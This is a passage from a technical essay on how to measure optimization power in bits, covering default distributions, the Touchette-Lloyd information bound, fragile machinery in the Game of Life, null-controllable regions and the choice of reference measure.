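Choosing the last default removes the ball's score, but the same choice can also remove the score of a much more impressive system. Altair's other example is a rocket that carries samples from the planet back to Earth. An observer could assume that the samples might end up anywhere in the space containing both planets, take into account how much energy the fuel releases, or consider only orbits with that energy that pass through the launch site. The more the observer assumes about the rocket, the less surprising its arrival becomes, and an observer who includes its flight program in the default will hardly be surprised at all.

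Altair also mentions that a probe reaches the bottom of a crater almost regardless of what is inside it, whereas a rocket won't get off the ground unless its parts are arranged in a very specific way. This suggests using a random arrangement of the parts as the default. The ball would then score close to zero, because rearranging its inside doesn't change where it rolls as long as it stays round. The rocket would keep its high score, since it would stay on the ground if its parts were rearranged.

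But the result depends on which parts we rearrange. If we reshape the ground instead of the ball, the valley disappears and the score returns to 19.9 bits. A default based on rearranging or removing a part requires us to divide the system into the optimizer and everything else. Flint avoids this division by considering the system as a whole.

To separate the robot's contribution from the valley's, we can use the ball's behavior without the robot as the default. In the open valley, the ball would have reached the bottom anyway, so the robot scores zero. In a valley where obstacles would stop all but one ball in 1,024, the robot scores 10 bits each time it gets the ball to the bottom. This is a sensible measure of the difference the robot makes, but not of its ability, because the same robot scores differently in the two valleys.

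### Subtracting the average

In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair proposes another correction, for systems that tend to move up or down the ranking by default. His *counterfactual optimization* is the number of bits gained in one run minus the average number gained over a set X of starting states:

counterfactual optimization = gain of this run − average gain over X.

We can test this on the ball by ranking positions by their distance from the lowest point. A position on the rim scores 0 bits, and one halfway to the rim scores 2, because a quarter of the valley's area is at least as close to the lowest point. The average starting position scores about 1.4 bits. Every run ends at 19.9 bits, so the average gain is about 18.5. A ball that starts on the rim gains 1.4 bits more than the average, while one that starts halfway gains about 0.6 bits less. Subtracting the average gain therefore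 removes the valley's effect and leaves scores that depend only on where each ball started.

The average score over X is zero for every system, however strong, so even a robot that gets the ball past every obstacle scores zero on average if every start in X includes it. To give the robot credit, X must include states in which it is missing or broken. Altair allows X to contain all possible starting states, which would include those. But it would also include states with flat ground, where balls don't roll anywhere, so the valley would get credit again.

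Altair suggests that measures of this kind would let people discuss bottle caps as optimizers more precisely. A reader thought the relevant idea was robustness instead, because a bottle cap stops keeping the water in if someone changes its environment. But robustness wouldn't exclude a ball that can recover from many pushes.

### Does knowing the mechanism remove the score?

Garrett Baker, a reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, raised a general objection to defaults. If we measure optimization by how unlikely the outcome was, then learning how an agent works should make its results look less optimized. An optimization algorithm would no longer count as an optimizer to the programmer who wrote it and knows where it will end up.

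Altair replied that the default describes what to expect if no optimizer is present. Someone who knows about the optimizer can still ask how surprising the outcome would have been without it. Their knowledge makes the outcome less surprising to them, but doesn't make the system less of an optimizer. Baker answered that nothing would then be an optimizer to someone who knew everything. He compared the approach to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world, which would explain little about what atoms are. Altair responded that he defines optimization as a system's state moving up a ranking, and that the bits only measure how much of this happens. Similarly, length measures how much of an object there is, but nobody defines an object as a thing with length.

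Another commenter replied to Baker with a numerical example. Suppose someone thinks a messy room has a one in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without a tidying robot. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits. This score doesn't depend on any uncertainty about the robot. If the person becomes more certain that the room would have stayed messy and lowers the chance to one in 4,096, the score rises to 12 bits. More knowledge can therefore raise the score as well as lower it.

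The discussion then turned to whether there is any fact about what would have happened without the robot, since only one course of events actually happens. The commenter suggested replacing the imagined world with a controlled experiment, in which someone sets up the same messy room twice, puts the robot in only one of the two setups, and compares the results.

This is a good answer for the robot, but the same experiment also gives the valley a high score. Someone can release one ball in a valley and another on flat ground. The ball in the valley ends up at the lowest point and the other stays put, so the valley scores 19.9 bits however well the experimenter understands gravity. If the default may include knowledge of how a system works, the ball scores zero, but so does any robot we understand well. Otherwise, the robot and the valley both keep their scores. Treating them differently requires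 a reason to include gravity in the default but leave out the robot's program, and the bit count doesn't provide one.

*Bridging expected utility maximization and optimization* (2022) reaches a similar difficulty from Flint's definition, which requires the target to be small. The post considers probability the most natural measure of size. But once an observer knows that an optimizer is heading for the target, the target is likely, so it is no longer small. A commenter suggested using the target's probability without an agent, or with an agent that acts at random. The post's reply was that this probability can be hard to specify, but that it is easier if the observer doesn't know whether an agent is present, because the observer's beliefs then already include a case without one. The reply didn't offer this as a definition, because the system would no longer count as an optimizing system once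 the observer became certain of the optimizer. It favored treating the state space, its dynamics and the target as parts of an observer's model.

### Two buttons

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the best world is a far smaller target, so pressing its button scores many more bits.

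Using a different default closes most of the gap. Suppose the best world has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ under a uniform measure, so it scores 100 bits. If the default is instead a random choice between the two buttons, the best world has probability one half and scores 1 bit. The taco scores zero, because both buttons lead to something at least as good as a taco. The other 99 bits of the best world's score come from what the button does rather than from the skill of the person who presses it.

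The same reasoning applies to someone who pushes a ball over the rim of a valley. The push may determine which valley the ball ends up in, but gravity then carries it to the bottom. Flint describes people using their agency in this way when they move the world into a basin and then stop intervening.

The commenter considered using a better default distribution but was not satisfied with that solution. A taco is more likely to turn up in Berkeley than in a desert, so getting one in a desert should score higher. Working out how much higher requires knowing how likely tacos are in both places, and the commenter thought that finding the default distribution was essentially "the entire problem".

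### A stronger player standing by

Removing the supposed optimizer can also give the wrong default. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan discusses definitions that count a system as optimizing for a goal if the goal is achieved to a greater degree than it would be with the system missing or randomly scrambled. He had previously used bottle caps as examples of things that meet this condition without being optimizers, and here he describes an optimizer that doesn't meet it.

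Filan's example adapts a thought experiment about moral responsibility. Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, without knowing that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided not to. She seems responsible for the shooting even though she couldn't have avoided it. In his version, a fairly good Go player is trying to win. Shin Jinseo, one of the best players in the world, stands behind the player and will take over if the player vanishes or starts making very bad moves.

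Suppose the player wins 60 percent of such games, Shin would win 99 percent, and someone who moved at random would win one in a million. A win then scores about 20 bits compared with random moves, but only 0.01 bits compared with what would happen if the player vanished. The player's presence even lowers the chance of winning, from 99 to 60 percent. Yet the player is clearly trying to win and may be playing skillfully.

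Filan thinks Flint's definition handles this case better, because it depends on whether the whole system tends toward a win, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent. A commenter defended the condition by questioning the player's goal. If the player wanted only for their side to win, not letting Shin play would be a mistake, but the player may instead be optimizing to win without help or to have fun. To keep people from explaining away every failure this way, the commenter would require the goal to be simple.

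The commenter saw a remaining problem, which is that the player doesn't know Shin is there. Someone who has spent her whole life in a room with a button might have overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, when in fact it destroys them. If she presses it, an observer who judges only by the results would conclude that she wants to destroy paintings. To avoid that mistake, the observer has to know what she believes, and neither basin size nor target size includes that information.

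A robot or a valley could have a substitute. If a second robot is ready to carry the ball whenever the first fails, removing the first changes nothing, so the first robot's score falls to zero. Removing both robots restores the score, but then someone has to decide which parts of the surroundings count as substitutes.

### Giving credit only for feedback

A ball rolls into a valley without using any information about where it is, whereas a robot has to find the ball before carrying it anywhere. Perhaps only the part of the result that depends on information about the ball's position should count.

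Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a bound on how much this information can help. They measure uncertainty about a system's state X by its *entropy*,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

For n equally likely states, the entropy is log₂ n. *Open-loop* control acts without regard to the current state, like a sprinkler on a timer. *Closed-loop* control uses a measurement, like a sprinkler that checks whether the soil is dry. The *mutual information* I(X;C) is the number of bits that the controller's state C provides about X. If ΔH is the reduction in entropy from start to finish, the bound is

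ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_open is the most that open-loop control can achieve. Each bit of information can therefore remove at most one more bit of entropy than the best blind action could.

Their example is a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, with a controller that can leave it alone or flip it. A controller that can't see the bit can't reduce its entropy, because a flipped random bit is still random. A controller that sees it can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the bit always ends at 0. This uses one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy. If the controller's sensor is right only 90 percent of the time, it provides about 0.53 bits of information. The final bit is then 0 in 90 percent of runs, and its entropy is about 0.47 bits, so the reduction again equals the information.

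The reason for the bound is fairly simple. As Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explain, a closed-loop controller is equivalent to a collection of open-loop controllers. Once it has made a measurement c, it applies the same action to all the states it can't tell apart. For those states, the reduction is at most ΔH_open, if we define ΔH_open as the maximum over every possible starting distribution. Averaging over the measurements gives

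H(X|C) − H(X′|C) ≤ ΔH_open,

where X′ is the final state and H(X|C) is the uncertainty that remains about X after the measurement. Since H(X|C) equals H(X) − I(X;C), and H(X′|C) can't exceed H(X′), the bound follows.

For a ball in a valley, the mutual information is zero. If the ball is equally likely to start anywhere in its basin and ends inside the target, its entropy falls by at least the log ratio. Gravity and friction therefore remove at least 19.9 bits of entropy without any measurement. Touchette and Lloyd call such dynamics dissipative, meaning that they turn many possible states into fewer. They point out that a controller with dissipative actions wouldn't have needed information in the one-bit example.

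The piston that pushed 100 gas molecules into the left half of a box also gets no credit for feedback, since it moves the same way however the molecules are arranged. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a guide to the bound, makes the same distinction with earplugs and noise-canceling headphones. Earplugs reduce noise without any information about it, while the headphones detect the incoming sound and produce an inverted wave that cancels it.

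### What the bound can and can't tell us about a robot

Suppose the robot works on flat ground and can only move the ball by a distance and direction that it chooses in advance. Without information about the ball's position, the robot can shift the range of possible positions but not narrow it. To bring the ball to one patch out of a million, the robot needs at least 19.9 bits of information about where the ball is. An observer who sees the robot succeed every time can infer that it has this information.

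In the valley, the observer can't infer from the result that the robot has any information about the ball. The best blind action, doing nothing, already removes 19.9 bits, so the bound is consistent with the robot having no information, even though it may be watching the ball as carefully as before.

The bound also depends on what a controller can do. The six-switch machine turns all six switches on whatever their positions, so it needs no information about them. A machine that could only flip switches would need 6 bits of information, to know which ones were off, to produce the same result. Both machines have the same basin and target, so both have a log ratio of 6 bits. A measure that credited only feedback would give the flipping machine 6 bits and the six-switch machine zero, although someone who just wants the switches on has no reason to prefer either.

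The guide illustrates the bound with a game. A computer picks a random string of five binary digits, and the player submits a five-digit string of their own. If the strings match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the string it picked. The player tries to make the output's entropy as low as possible.

| Digits the player can see | Entropy of the output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 bits |
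| 1 | 4.85 bits |
| 2 | About 4.6 bits |
| 5 | 0 bits |

The first digit the player sees lowers the entropy by only 0.09 bits, well below the one bit the bound allows. A player could also see all five digits and submit the opposite of each. The strings would then never match, and the entropy would stay at 5 bits. Information makes a larger reduction possible but doesn't ensure it, so the amount of information isn't a measure of success either.

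Success also gives only a loose lower bound on how much information the player had. A player who always gets 00000 reduces the entropy by 5 bits. A blind player can remove at most 1 bit, when 00000 and one other string are equally likely at the start. The bound therefore proves only that the successful player had at least 4 bits of information. The true minimum is about 4.8 bits, because the player has to match every string except 00000, which gives the right output whatever the player submits.

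Robots act over many steps, which weakens the result further. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) explains that one can try to extend the bound by adding up the information each action contains about the state at that moment. But this leaves out information the controller has stored from earlier measurements, so some strategies may remove more entropy than the sum allows.

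Feedback can also matter when the entropy doesn't fall. Touchette and Lloyd apply their bound to chaotic systems, where small differences between states grow. If the uncertainty about a state doubles at every step, a controller needs at least one bit of information per step just to keep the uncertainty from growing. A robot balancing a ball on a hilltop has the same problem, whereas a ball at the bottom of a valley stays there without help.

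Entropy also doesn't depend on which spot the ball ends up in, so a robot that always carries the ball to one spot on the rim reduces entropy as much as one that always carries it to the bottom. The bound therefore concerns how narrowly a controller can restrict the outcome, and one still has to check whether it was the right outcome.

### Steering in unfamiliar environments

In a review of *The ground of optimization*, Kosoy argues that Flint's definition leaves out learning, summarizing the difference as "agency = optimization + learning". An agent can steer a whole class of possible worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Kosoy sees the same idea in reinforcement learning theory and in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight.

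Kosoy insists on learning because defining the risk from AI by optimization alone would put it in the same category as pandemics, runaway global warming and accidents in particle accelerators, which call for very different solutions. Bacteria optimize for infection, a warming climate may optimize for higher temperatures, and a bubble of lower-energy vacuum would optimize for expansion.

We can test this criterion by planting a flag in each of sixteen valleys. The flag is at the lowest point in only one of them. A ball released in a randomly chosen valley reaches the flag one time in sixteen, while a robot that explores until it finds a route can reach it in all sixteen.

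If we treat the choice of valley as part of the starting state, learning widens the basin. The ball's basin covers a sixteenth of the enlarged space, so its log ratio falls from 19.9 to 15.9 bits, while the robot still scores 19.9. The ball loses only four bits for failing in fifteen of the sixteen valleys, and it still scores higher than the yeast network.

The criterion also depends on how we describe the target. If the target is the lowest point of whichever valley the ball is in, the ball succeeds in all sixteen valleys without identifying which one it is in or learning anything, because gravity takes it there each time. To exclude the ball, we need a class of environments that includes many where rolling downhill leads away from the goal. Kosoy's appeal to very broad classes therefore makes sense, but with a broad class we also have to decide how much weight to give each environment.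 A robot that memorized sixteen routes and recognized each valley from its shape would also succeed every time. We could distinguish it from a robot that can learn new routes only by testing them in unfamiliar valleys.

### Changing the target

Retargetability also separates the ball from the robot, because a microscopic change to a ball generally won't send it to a different place. Flint places a tree between the two. It grows to full size from many starting conditions and can sprout again after someone cuts through its trunk, but changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the genetic code in all its cells at once.

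Suppose the robot's memory holds the number of its target patch, one of a million in the valley. Twenty binary digits are enough to number them all, so changing at most twenty memory cells can send the ball to any patch. A ball rolling on its own can settle only in the lowest patch unless someone reshapes the ground. The log ratio is about 19.9 bits for that ball and for each of the robot's possible targets, so it doesn't show that the robot can choose among them.

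However, a system can be easy to retarget without being a sophisticated optimizer. The square-root program does little more than roll a number down a mathematical valley, yet changing one digit gives it a new target. Moving a railroad switch a few centimeters can send a train to a different city, although the switch doesn't measure or learn anything. Retargetability also doesn't show how reliably a system reaches its target, such as how often the train arrives. Any comparison of the robot with the ball has to consider this, because the same memory cells that make the robot easy to redirect also make it easy to break.

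## Why can a strong optimizer have a narrow basin?

A robot may be excellent at its task and still have a narrow basin if flipping one memory cell can disable it. A basin can also be narrow because the task is impossible from most starting states, so even the best possible controller succeeds from only a few.

### Machinery that breaks easily

Unlike the probe that rolls into a crater, Altair's sample-carrying rocket needs its sensors, actuators, computers and cooling systems to be arranged almost exactly right. If the state space includes every arrangement of the available atoms, the rocket's basin is a far smaller share of it than the probe's. Yet in his *Draft*, Altair considers the rocket's outcome much more impressive.

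A tree's basin is narrow in the same sense. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint imagines a sealed cube of soil and air, 100 meters on a side, with one tree growing in it. Nearly all arrangements of the atoms in the cube are a uniform gas. A tiny fraction contain soil, and an even tinier fraction contain a living tree. Only the arrangements with a living tree lead to a full-grown one. Flint still considers the tree highly robust, because it keeps growing after someone moves the soil, strips off leaves or cuts a branch. These changes leave the tree in its basin. Randomly rearranging all its atoms would take it out, but trees never face that, so the basin fraction under that measure shows little about how they cope with storms or axes.

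Duplication helps protect the tree. Every cell has its own copy of the DNA, so damage to a few copies is unlikely to affect the tree's growth. A robot may have only one copy of a critical instruction.

Nobody can count the arrangements of atoms that make a living tree, but exact counts exist for a glider, the small moving pattern in the Game of Life. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, considered a patch of 78 cells, large enough for a glider and the two layers of cells around it. They divided all 2⁷⁸ settings of the patch into three groups:

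| Setting of the patch | Number of settings |
|---|---|
| No glider in the center | 3.02 × 10²³ |
| A glider that the next step destroys | 1.44 × 10¹⁷ |
| A glider that survives the next step | 1.83 × 10¹⁴ |

About one setting in 2.1 million has a glider in the center, and only one in 786 of those gliders lasts another step. In this count, half the surrounding cells are alive on average, which is much more crowded than a typical board. On an empty board, a glider travels forever. Krakovna and Kumar don't count a glider as an optimizing system because it doesn't return to its original course after a disturbance, so these figures measure only how easily a working pattern breaks.

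### A 10-bit object and a 30-bit machine

An invented example shows how fragile machinery affects the log ratio. An object has 10 bits of state, so it has 1,024 possible positions, only one of which is correct. The machine that moves it has 30 bits of state, or about 1.07 billion settings, and works in only one of them. In that setting, it puts the object in the correct position and stays in working order. In any other setting, it does nothing. We count all 2⁴⁰ combinations of position and setting equally.

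Suppose the target is "object in place, machine intact". Only one combination qualifies. If the machine starts in its working setting, it reaches the target from all 1,024 positions of the object, so the log ratio is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits.

Now suppose the target is "object in place, machine in any state". This target contains 2³⁰ combinations. The basin contains the same 2³⁰, because an object that starts in the right place next to a broken machine stays there. The working machine adds the 1,023 starts from which it has to move the object. The score is

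log₂( (2³⁰ + 1,023) / 2³⁰ ) ≈ 0.0000014 bits.

The machine behaves the same way in both calculations, and its 30 bits restrict the starts from which it can move the object whichever target we choose. If the target requires an intact machine, this restriction applies to both the basin and the target, so it cancels out of the ratio of their sizes. If the target doesn't require one, it also includes combinations in which the object is in place but the machine is broken. These outnumber the starts from which the machine moves the object by about a million to one.

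We can vary the machine's fragility by changing f, the fraction of its settings in which it works. With the target that ignores the machine's condition, the score is log₂(1 + 1,023f) bits, which is 10 bits if every setting works, about 9 if half do, and 1 if only one in 1,023 does. With the target that requires a working machine, the score is 10 bits for every f above zero, so fragility affects the score only under the first target.

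Informal descriptions often leave this choice open. Flint's target for the building crew is a house that matches the blueprint, and he doesn't say whether the builders have to be alive at the end. Altair ranks every state with the samples safely on Earth above every other state, whatever happened to the rocket. Ignoring the machinery's condition is reasonable for a delivery, since nobody needs the rocket afterwards, but it would be a mistake for a thermostat, because a room at the right temperature won't stay there if the thermostat is broken. The problem doesn't arise for Flint's tree, because the tree is both the machinery and the result.

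Flint's clause about perturbations is a reason to require an intact machine, because if someone nudges an object beside a broken machine, nothing brings the object back. If we exclude every start that has a broken machine, the basin shrinks to 1,024 combinations. With the larger target of 2³⁰, the log ratio would then be −20 bits, and the system would fail Flint's requirement that the target be smaller than the basin.

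### Counting only starts with the machine intact

One remedy is to hold the machine in its working setting and vary only the object. All 1,024 states in this smaller space lead to the target, so the basin fraction is 100 percent. The log ratio and the relative entropy are both 10 bits. Over all 2⁴⁰ combinations, the relative entropy for the target with an intact machine was only about eight billionths of a bit, because a random start almost always has a broken machine.

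This remedy requires drawing a line between the machine and the object, which Flint wanted to avoid. He uses *duality* to mean how clearly a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A robot moving a vase divides easily, but a tree doesn't, because its DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell, and the cell needs water and energy from the rest of the tree.

Filan's liver example shows another difficulty. A person can't earn money without a working liver, so is the liver an optimizer for making money? Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that the question of which part does the optimizing needn't have an answer. He compares it to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

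In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair suggests looking for the line by changing parts of a system and running it again. If changing some cells on a Game of Life board ruins the result, he thinks it reasonable to say the optimizer is in those cells. By this test, the liver would be part of the optimizer. He makes an exception for changes that create a threat from outside, such as a new glider that crashes into the machinery. The empty cells where the glider appeared were not part of the optimizer, even though the optimizer needed them to be empty to succeed. He also expects some optimizers to have no particular location. If someone destroyed any one square mile of the Earth's surface, for example, the rest of the biosphere would eventually fill it in.

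Deciding what counts as "intact" is also difficult. If it means "able to do the job", the remedy is circular, and a machine that works in half its settings scores the same as one that works in only one setting in a billion. The condition has to be something an inspector could check without running the machine, such as whether its parts match a drawing.

The definitions in Krakovna and Kumar's *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* limit the drawback of the remedy, because they need the line between the pattern and its surroundings only at the start of a run. They place an exact copy of the pattern in every context, by default with a cleared margin of one cell around it, so every run starts with the pattern intact. After that, the whole board follows the same rules, and a glider that was already on its way can still hit the pattern. Such damage can count against the pattern, depending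 on which boards the test includes.

### Flipping one cell of a glider gun

Altair proposed a direct test of fragile machinery in the same draft. A *glider gun* is a pattern that keeps producing gliders. Starting with a gun on an otherwise empty board, one would flip a single cell, run the board for 1,000 generations and count the gliders, then repeat this for every other cell. A histogram would show how many flips reduced the glider count by each amount. Altair expected most flips either to have no effect or to reduce the count to about zero. If the gun failed gradually, many flips would give results in between.

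Altair said he would still love to run the calculation. Part of the result is predictable without running it. A live cell at least three cells away from every other live cell dies at the next step without affecting anything else. The best-known gun fits in a rectangle of 36 by 9 cells, so only flips inside a rectangle of 40 by 13, or 520 cells, can matter. At least 94.8 percent of flips are therefore harmless on a board of 100 by 100 cells, and at least 99.9 percent on a board of 1,000 by 1,000. Because enlarging the board can make any gun look almost indestructible, anyone who runs the test should report the results for those 520 cells separately.

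The available evidence suggests that flipping a cell close to a gun usually does serious damage. The University of Toronto's teaching page *glider gun* lets students empty one of the gun's live cells, and says that this almost always has a profound effect. In *Life inside the game of life*, a forum user describes disturbing a *breeder*, a pattern that builds glider guns. This set off a chain reaction that destroyed most of the guns, but one survived, and its gliders gradually cleared a path through the debris. Neither source gives the counts that Altair wanted.

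Cika, Cohen and colleagues (2020) ran a more systematic experiment in *Resilient Life*, disturbing a large number of patterns and recording how well they recovered. They found that resilience was rare, though some structural features improved it. Reading notes on the paper, also titled *Resilient Life*, give more detail. The disturbances added or removed one or two live cells. Patterns with about half their cells alive seemed more resilient, and symmetry didn't help. No still life was the most resilient to more than one type of disturbance, so a single ranking by robustness would have been misleading.

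The block, a square of four live cells, shows why the type of disturbance matters. A reader named Oscar pointed out in the discussion of *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* that it recovers from the loss of any one cell but not from a live cell placed next to it. According to Oscar, changing anything in a typical pattern makes it explode into small, scattered debris. Whether any pattern can recover from a flip of any single cell was an open problem. *Conway's game Life perturbed* (2025) adds random flips to the game, so rare that the board has usually settled before the next one. Its main challenge is a related problem, whether any pattern or set of patterns can last forever under these conditions.

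Oscar also sketched how a robust pattern might work. When a glider hit its outer wall, the wall would collapse predictably and trigger machinery inside to build a new one. Repairs would be so slow that a second glider could destroy the pattern even if it arrived a million generations after the first. A more promising design would copy itself across the board, so that neighboring copies could replace any that exploded, much as a tree survives the loss of some of its cells.

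Changing the rules of the Game of Life can make the same kind of object far sturdier. *Computation with competing patterns in Life-like automaton* (2011) describes a variant in which a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly two live neighbors, and a live cell survives if it has two to five. Under these rules, some still lifes withstand every disturbance, including collisions with gliders. The smallest occupies 6 by 6 cells. These patterns aren't optimizers, because they only stay as they are, but they can contain explosions and form channels for signals in logical circuits. A machine's fragility therefore depends partly on the physics in which it has to work.

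### Easy to redirect, easy to disturb

Krakovna and Kumar suggest that robustness and retargetability may conflict. A retargetable pattern is always a small change away from pursuing something else, and its surroundings may happen to make that change.

Krakovna and Kumar's example is a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer, made of Life cells. The machine reads an input from a tape and writes an answer. Changing the input gives it a new target, the answer to the new input, so it can't be robust on boards where something overwrites its input. It can be both robust and retargetable on boards where the only other patterns are still lifes that don't touch it. Krakovna and Kumar leave open how strongly robustness and retargetability conflict in general.

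By definition, if a robot still reaches its original target after any change to r or fewer memory cells, no change that small can redirect it. But a slightly larger change may be enough. The last section's robot stored its target patch as twenty binary digits, and flipping any digit would change the number. If it instead stored three copies of each digit and used the majority value, a single flip would have no effect, but flipping two copies of the same digit could still redirect it.

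If each memory cell has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping by accident, the number goes wrong about 2 percent of the time when stored once and 0.006 percent of the time when stored in three copies. The extra copies make accidental redirection about 330 times less likely but only double the number of flips needed to redirect the robot deliberately. The conflict is much weaker when deliberate changes can follow a pattern that accidents rarely produce.

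A glider gun illustrates the same point. Krakovna and Kumar take four possible targets, each a glider in a different quarter of the board, and switch between them by rotating the gun. The rotation is small if we measure a change by the length of its description, but it alters many cells at once. Random damage would usually break the gun and almost never rotate it.

### Tasks that no controller can complete

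A perfect optimizer can still have a narrow basin. Yudkowsky called the program that plays provably correct checkers a maximally powerful optimizer for that game. But checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so no player can win from the opening position against a perfect opponent. If the target is such a win, the program's basin excludes the opening position.

A simple equation shows the same limit:

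dx/dt = x + u, with u between −1 and 1.

Here x is the signed distance from the target, which is at zero, and u is the controller's push. Without a push, x grows at a rate equal to its own size, like a pole that falls faster the farther it leans. At x = 1, the strongest opposing push exactly cancels this growth, so x can at best stay where it is. Beyond 1, x grows whatever the controller does. By symmetry, the same happens at −1 and below.

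From a start x₀ between 0 and 1, a full push toward zero gives

x(t) = 1 − (1 − x₀)eᵗ,

which reaches zero at time ln(1/(1 − x₀)). A start at 0.9 takes 2.3 units of time and a start at 0.999 takes 6.9. The best controller therefore succeeds from every start between −1 and 1, and from no others.

The equation dx/dt = −x describes a much easier task, since x shrinks toward zero from any start without a controller. Suppose the target in both tasks is any x within 0.001 of zero. The best controller for the hard task has a basin of length 2 and a target of length 0.002, so its log ratio is about 10 bits. If we count starting points from −1,000 to 1,000, the easy system has a log ratio of 19.9 bits. The gap grows by another bit each time that range doubles in length.

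Control theorists call the set of starts from which some permitted control can bring a system to zero the *null-controllable region*. For the hard task it is the interval between −1 and 1. Comparing a controller's basin with this region takes the difficulty of the task into account. We can do this for four controllers:

| Controller | Share of the null-controllable region | Time from 0.4 to 0.01 |
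|---|---|---|
| No push | 0% | Never |
| At most half the full push | 50% | 1.6 |
| A push of 1.1 times x, capped at 1 | 100% | 36.9 |
| Full push | 100% | 0.5 |

The comparison shows that the half-strength controller is weaker than it could be, and it no longer lowers the full push's score for starts from which success is impossible. But because the share of the region measures only which starts succeed, the gentle controller also gets 100 percent, even though it takes about 74 times as long as the full push.

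On the easy task, doing nothing also gets 100 percent. A fair comparison therefore needs both the basin without a controller and the largest possible basin. On the hard task, the basin has length 0 without a controller and can reach length 2 with one. On the easy task, the basin already covers the whole line without a controller, so a controller can't enlarge it.

The null-controllable region also depends on which actions we permit. If a stronger motor could push with a force of up to 10, the region would extend from −10 to 10, and the full push in the table would cover only a tenth of it. The manufacturer's limits determine the permitted actions for a fixed motor, but if the system could get a better motor, it is much less clear what the best possible controller would be.

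In more complicated systems, researchers can often find only part of the null-controllable region. *Local null controllability of the control-affine nonlinear systems with time-varying disturbances* (2017) works through an example with two state variables and two controls. The method approximates the system near zero by a linear one and bounds the error, which in this example is less than 1.73 times the squared distance from zero. This gives a ball that lies inside the region, though the region may be larger.

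Estimates of a controller's own basin have the same limitation. *Local stabilization of an unstable parabolic equation via saturated controls* (2019) studies an unstable equation of the type that describes heat flow, with limits on how hard the controls can push. The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that decreases along every trajectory in some region, as a ball's energy does while it settles, to show that the system returns from anywhere inside an ellipsoid. But the function is still decreasing at the ellipsoid's edge, so a slightly larger ellipsoid must also work, and the estimate is always too small.

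The ratio of two such underestimates can be too high or too low. To show that a controller's basin is at least 90 percent as large as any controller's could be, one needs a set of starts from which it certainly succeeds and proof that no controller could succeed from a set more than 1/0.9 times as large.

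## In what measure should the sizes be taken?

Most systems allow more than one reasonable reference measure, such as length, area or a count of states, and the score depends on which one we use.

### Relabeling the states

Suppose a machine grinds pellets with radii between 0 and 1 millimeter until every radius is below 0.1 millimeters. If we measure the target by its length on the radius scale, it is a tenth of the space, and the machine scores log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. If we instead use volume, which is proportional to the cube of the radius, and set the largest pellet's volume to 1, the same target runs from 0 to 0.001, and the machine scores about 10 bits. The two scales contain the same information, since each pellet's radius determines its volume.

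The choice of scale can also change which of two systems scores higher. A second machine coats pellets until every radius is above 0.95. By radius it scores 4.3 bits, more than the grinder. By volume its target runs from 0.857 to 1, so it scores only 2.8 bits, while the grinder scores 10.

Switching from millimeters to inches has no such effect, because it stretches the basin and the target by the same factor. Cubing stretches some parts of the scale more than others. In general, suppose a new measure ν gives each state a weight w per unit of the old measure μ. Then

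log ratio by ν = log ratio by μ + log₂( average w in the basin / average w in the target ).

If the largest weight in the basin or target is at most 2ᵏ times the smallest, the score changes by at most k bits. For the ball in the valley, we could measure the area of the sloping ground instead of its area on a map. If no slope is steeper than 45 degrees, the ground's area is at most √2 times its map area, so the score of 19.9 bits changes by at most half a bit. If we instead give equal weight to each meter of distance from the lowest point, the target covers a thousandth of the range and the ball scores only 10 bits.

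Relabeling doesn't change the score if the probabilities carry over to the new labels. If a tenth of the incoming pellets have a radius below 0.1, then a tenth of them have a volume below 0.001, and the score stays at 3.3 bits. The score changes only if we assume that equal intervals on the new scale are equally likely. The observer therefore has to justify the measure by something other than the choice of labels.

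### Finer resolution

Suppose a state has d coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and we record each one to a precision of e. There are then (1/e)ᵈ distinguishable states. A system that reaches a single one of them from every start scores

d log₂(1/e) bits,

which grows without limit as e shrinks. The billiard table's score of 319 bits came from this formula. Sixteen balls have 32 velocity coordinates, and we recorded each to a thousandth of its range. If we record velocities to the nearest millimeter per second instead of the nearest centimeter, the same table scores 425 bits.

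Finer resolution doesn't change the order of two systems with point targets in the same space, since both gain the same number of bits. It can change the order if the targets have different dimensions. Suppose one system on a square with sides of length 1 reaches a single point, but only from a thousandth of the square. Another system on the same square reaches a closed loop of length 1 from everywhere and circles it forever. Each time the resolution doubles, the first system gains two bits and the second gains one.

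| Precision | Point, small basin | Loop, full basin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.3 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 0.001 | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| 0.0001 | 16.6 bits | 13.3 bits |

Physics provides a natural limit on how finely to divide a system's possible states. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023) describes a standard division of positions and momenta into cells, whose size includes one factor of Planck's constant for each position-momentum pair. For a one-kilogram ball that moves along a 200-meter line at up to 14 meters per second in either direction, this gives about 2¹²³ cells. The score then has a finite limit, but reaching it would require far more precision than anyone could achieve when checking where the ball stopped. A tolerance that matters to the user, such as 10 centimeters, is usually a better choice.

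### Infinite spaces

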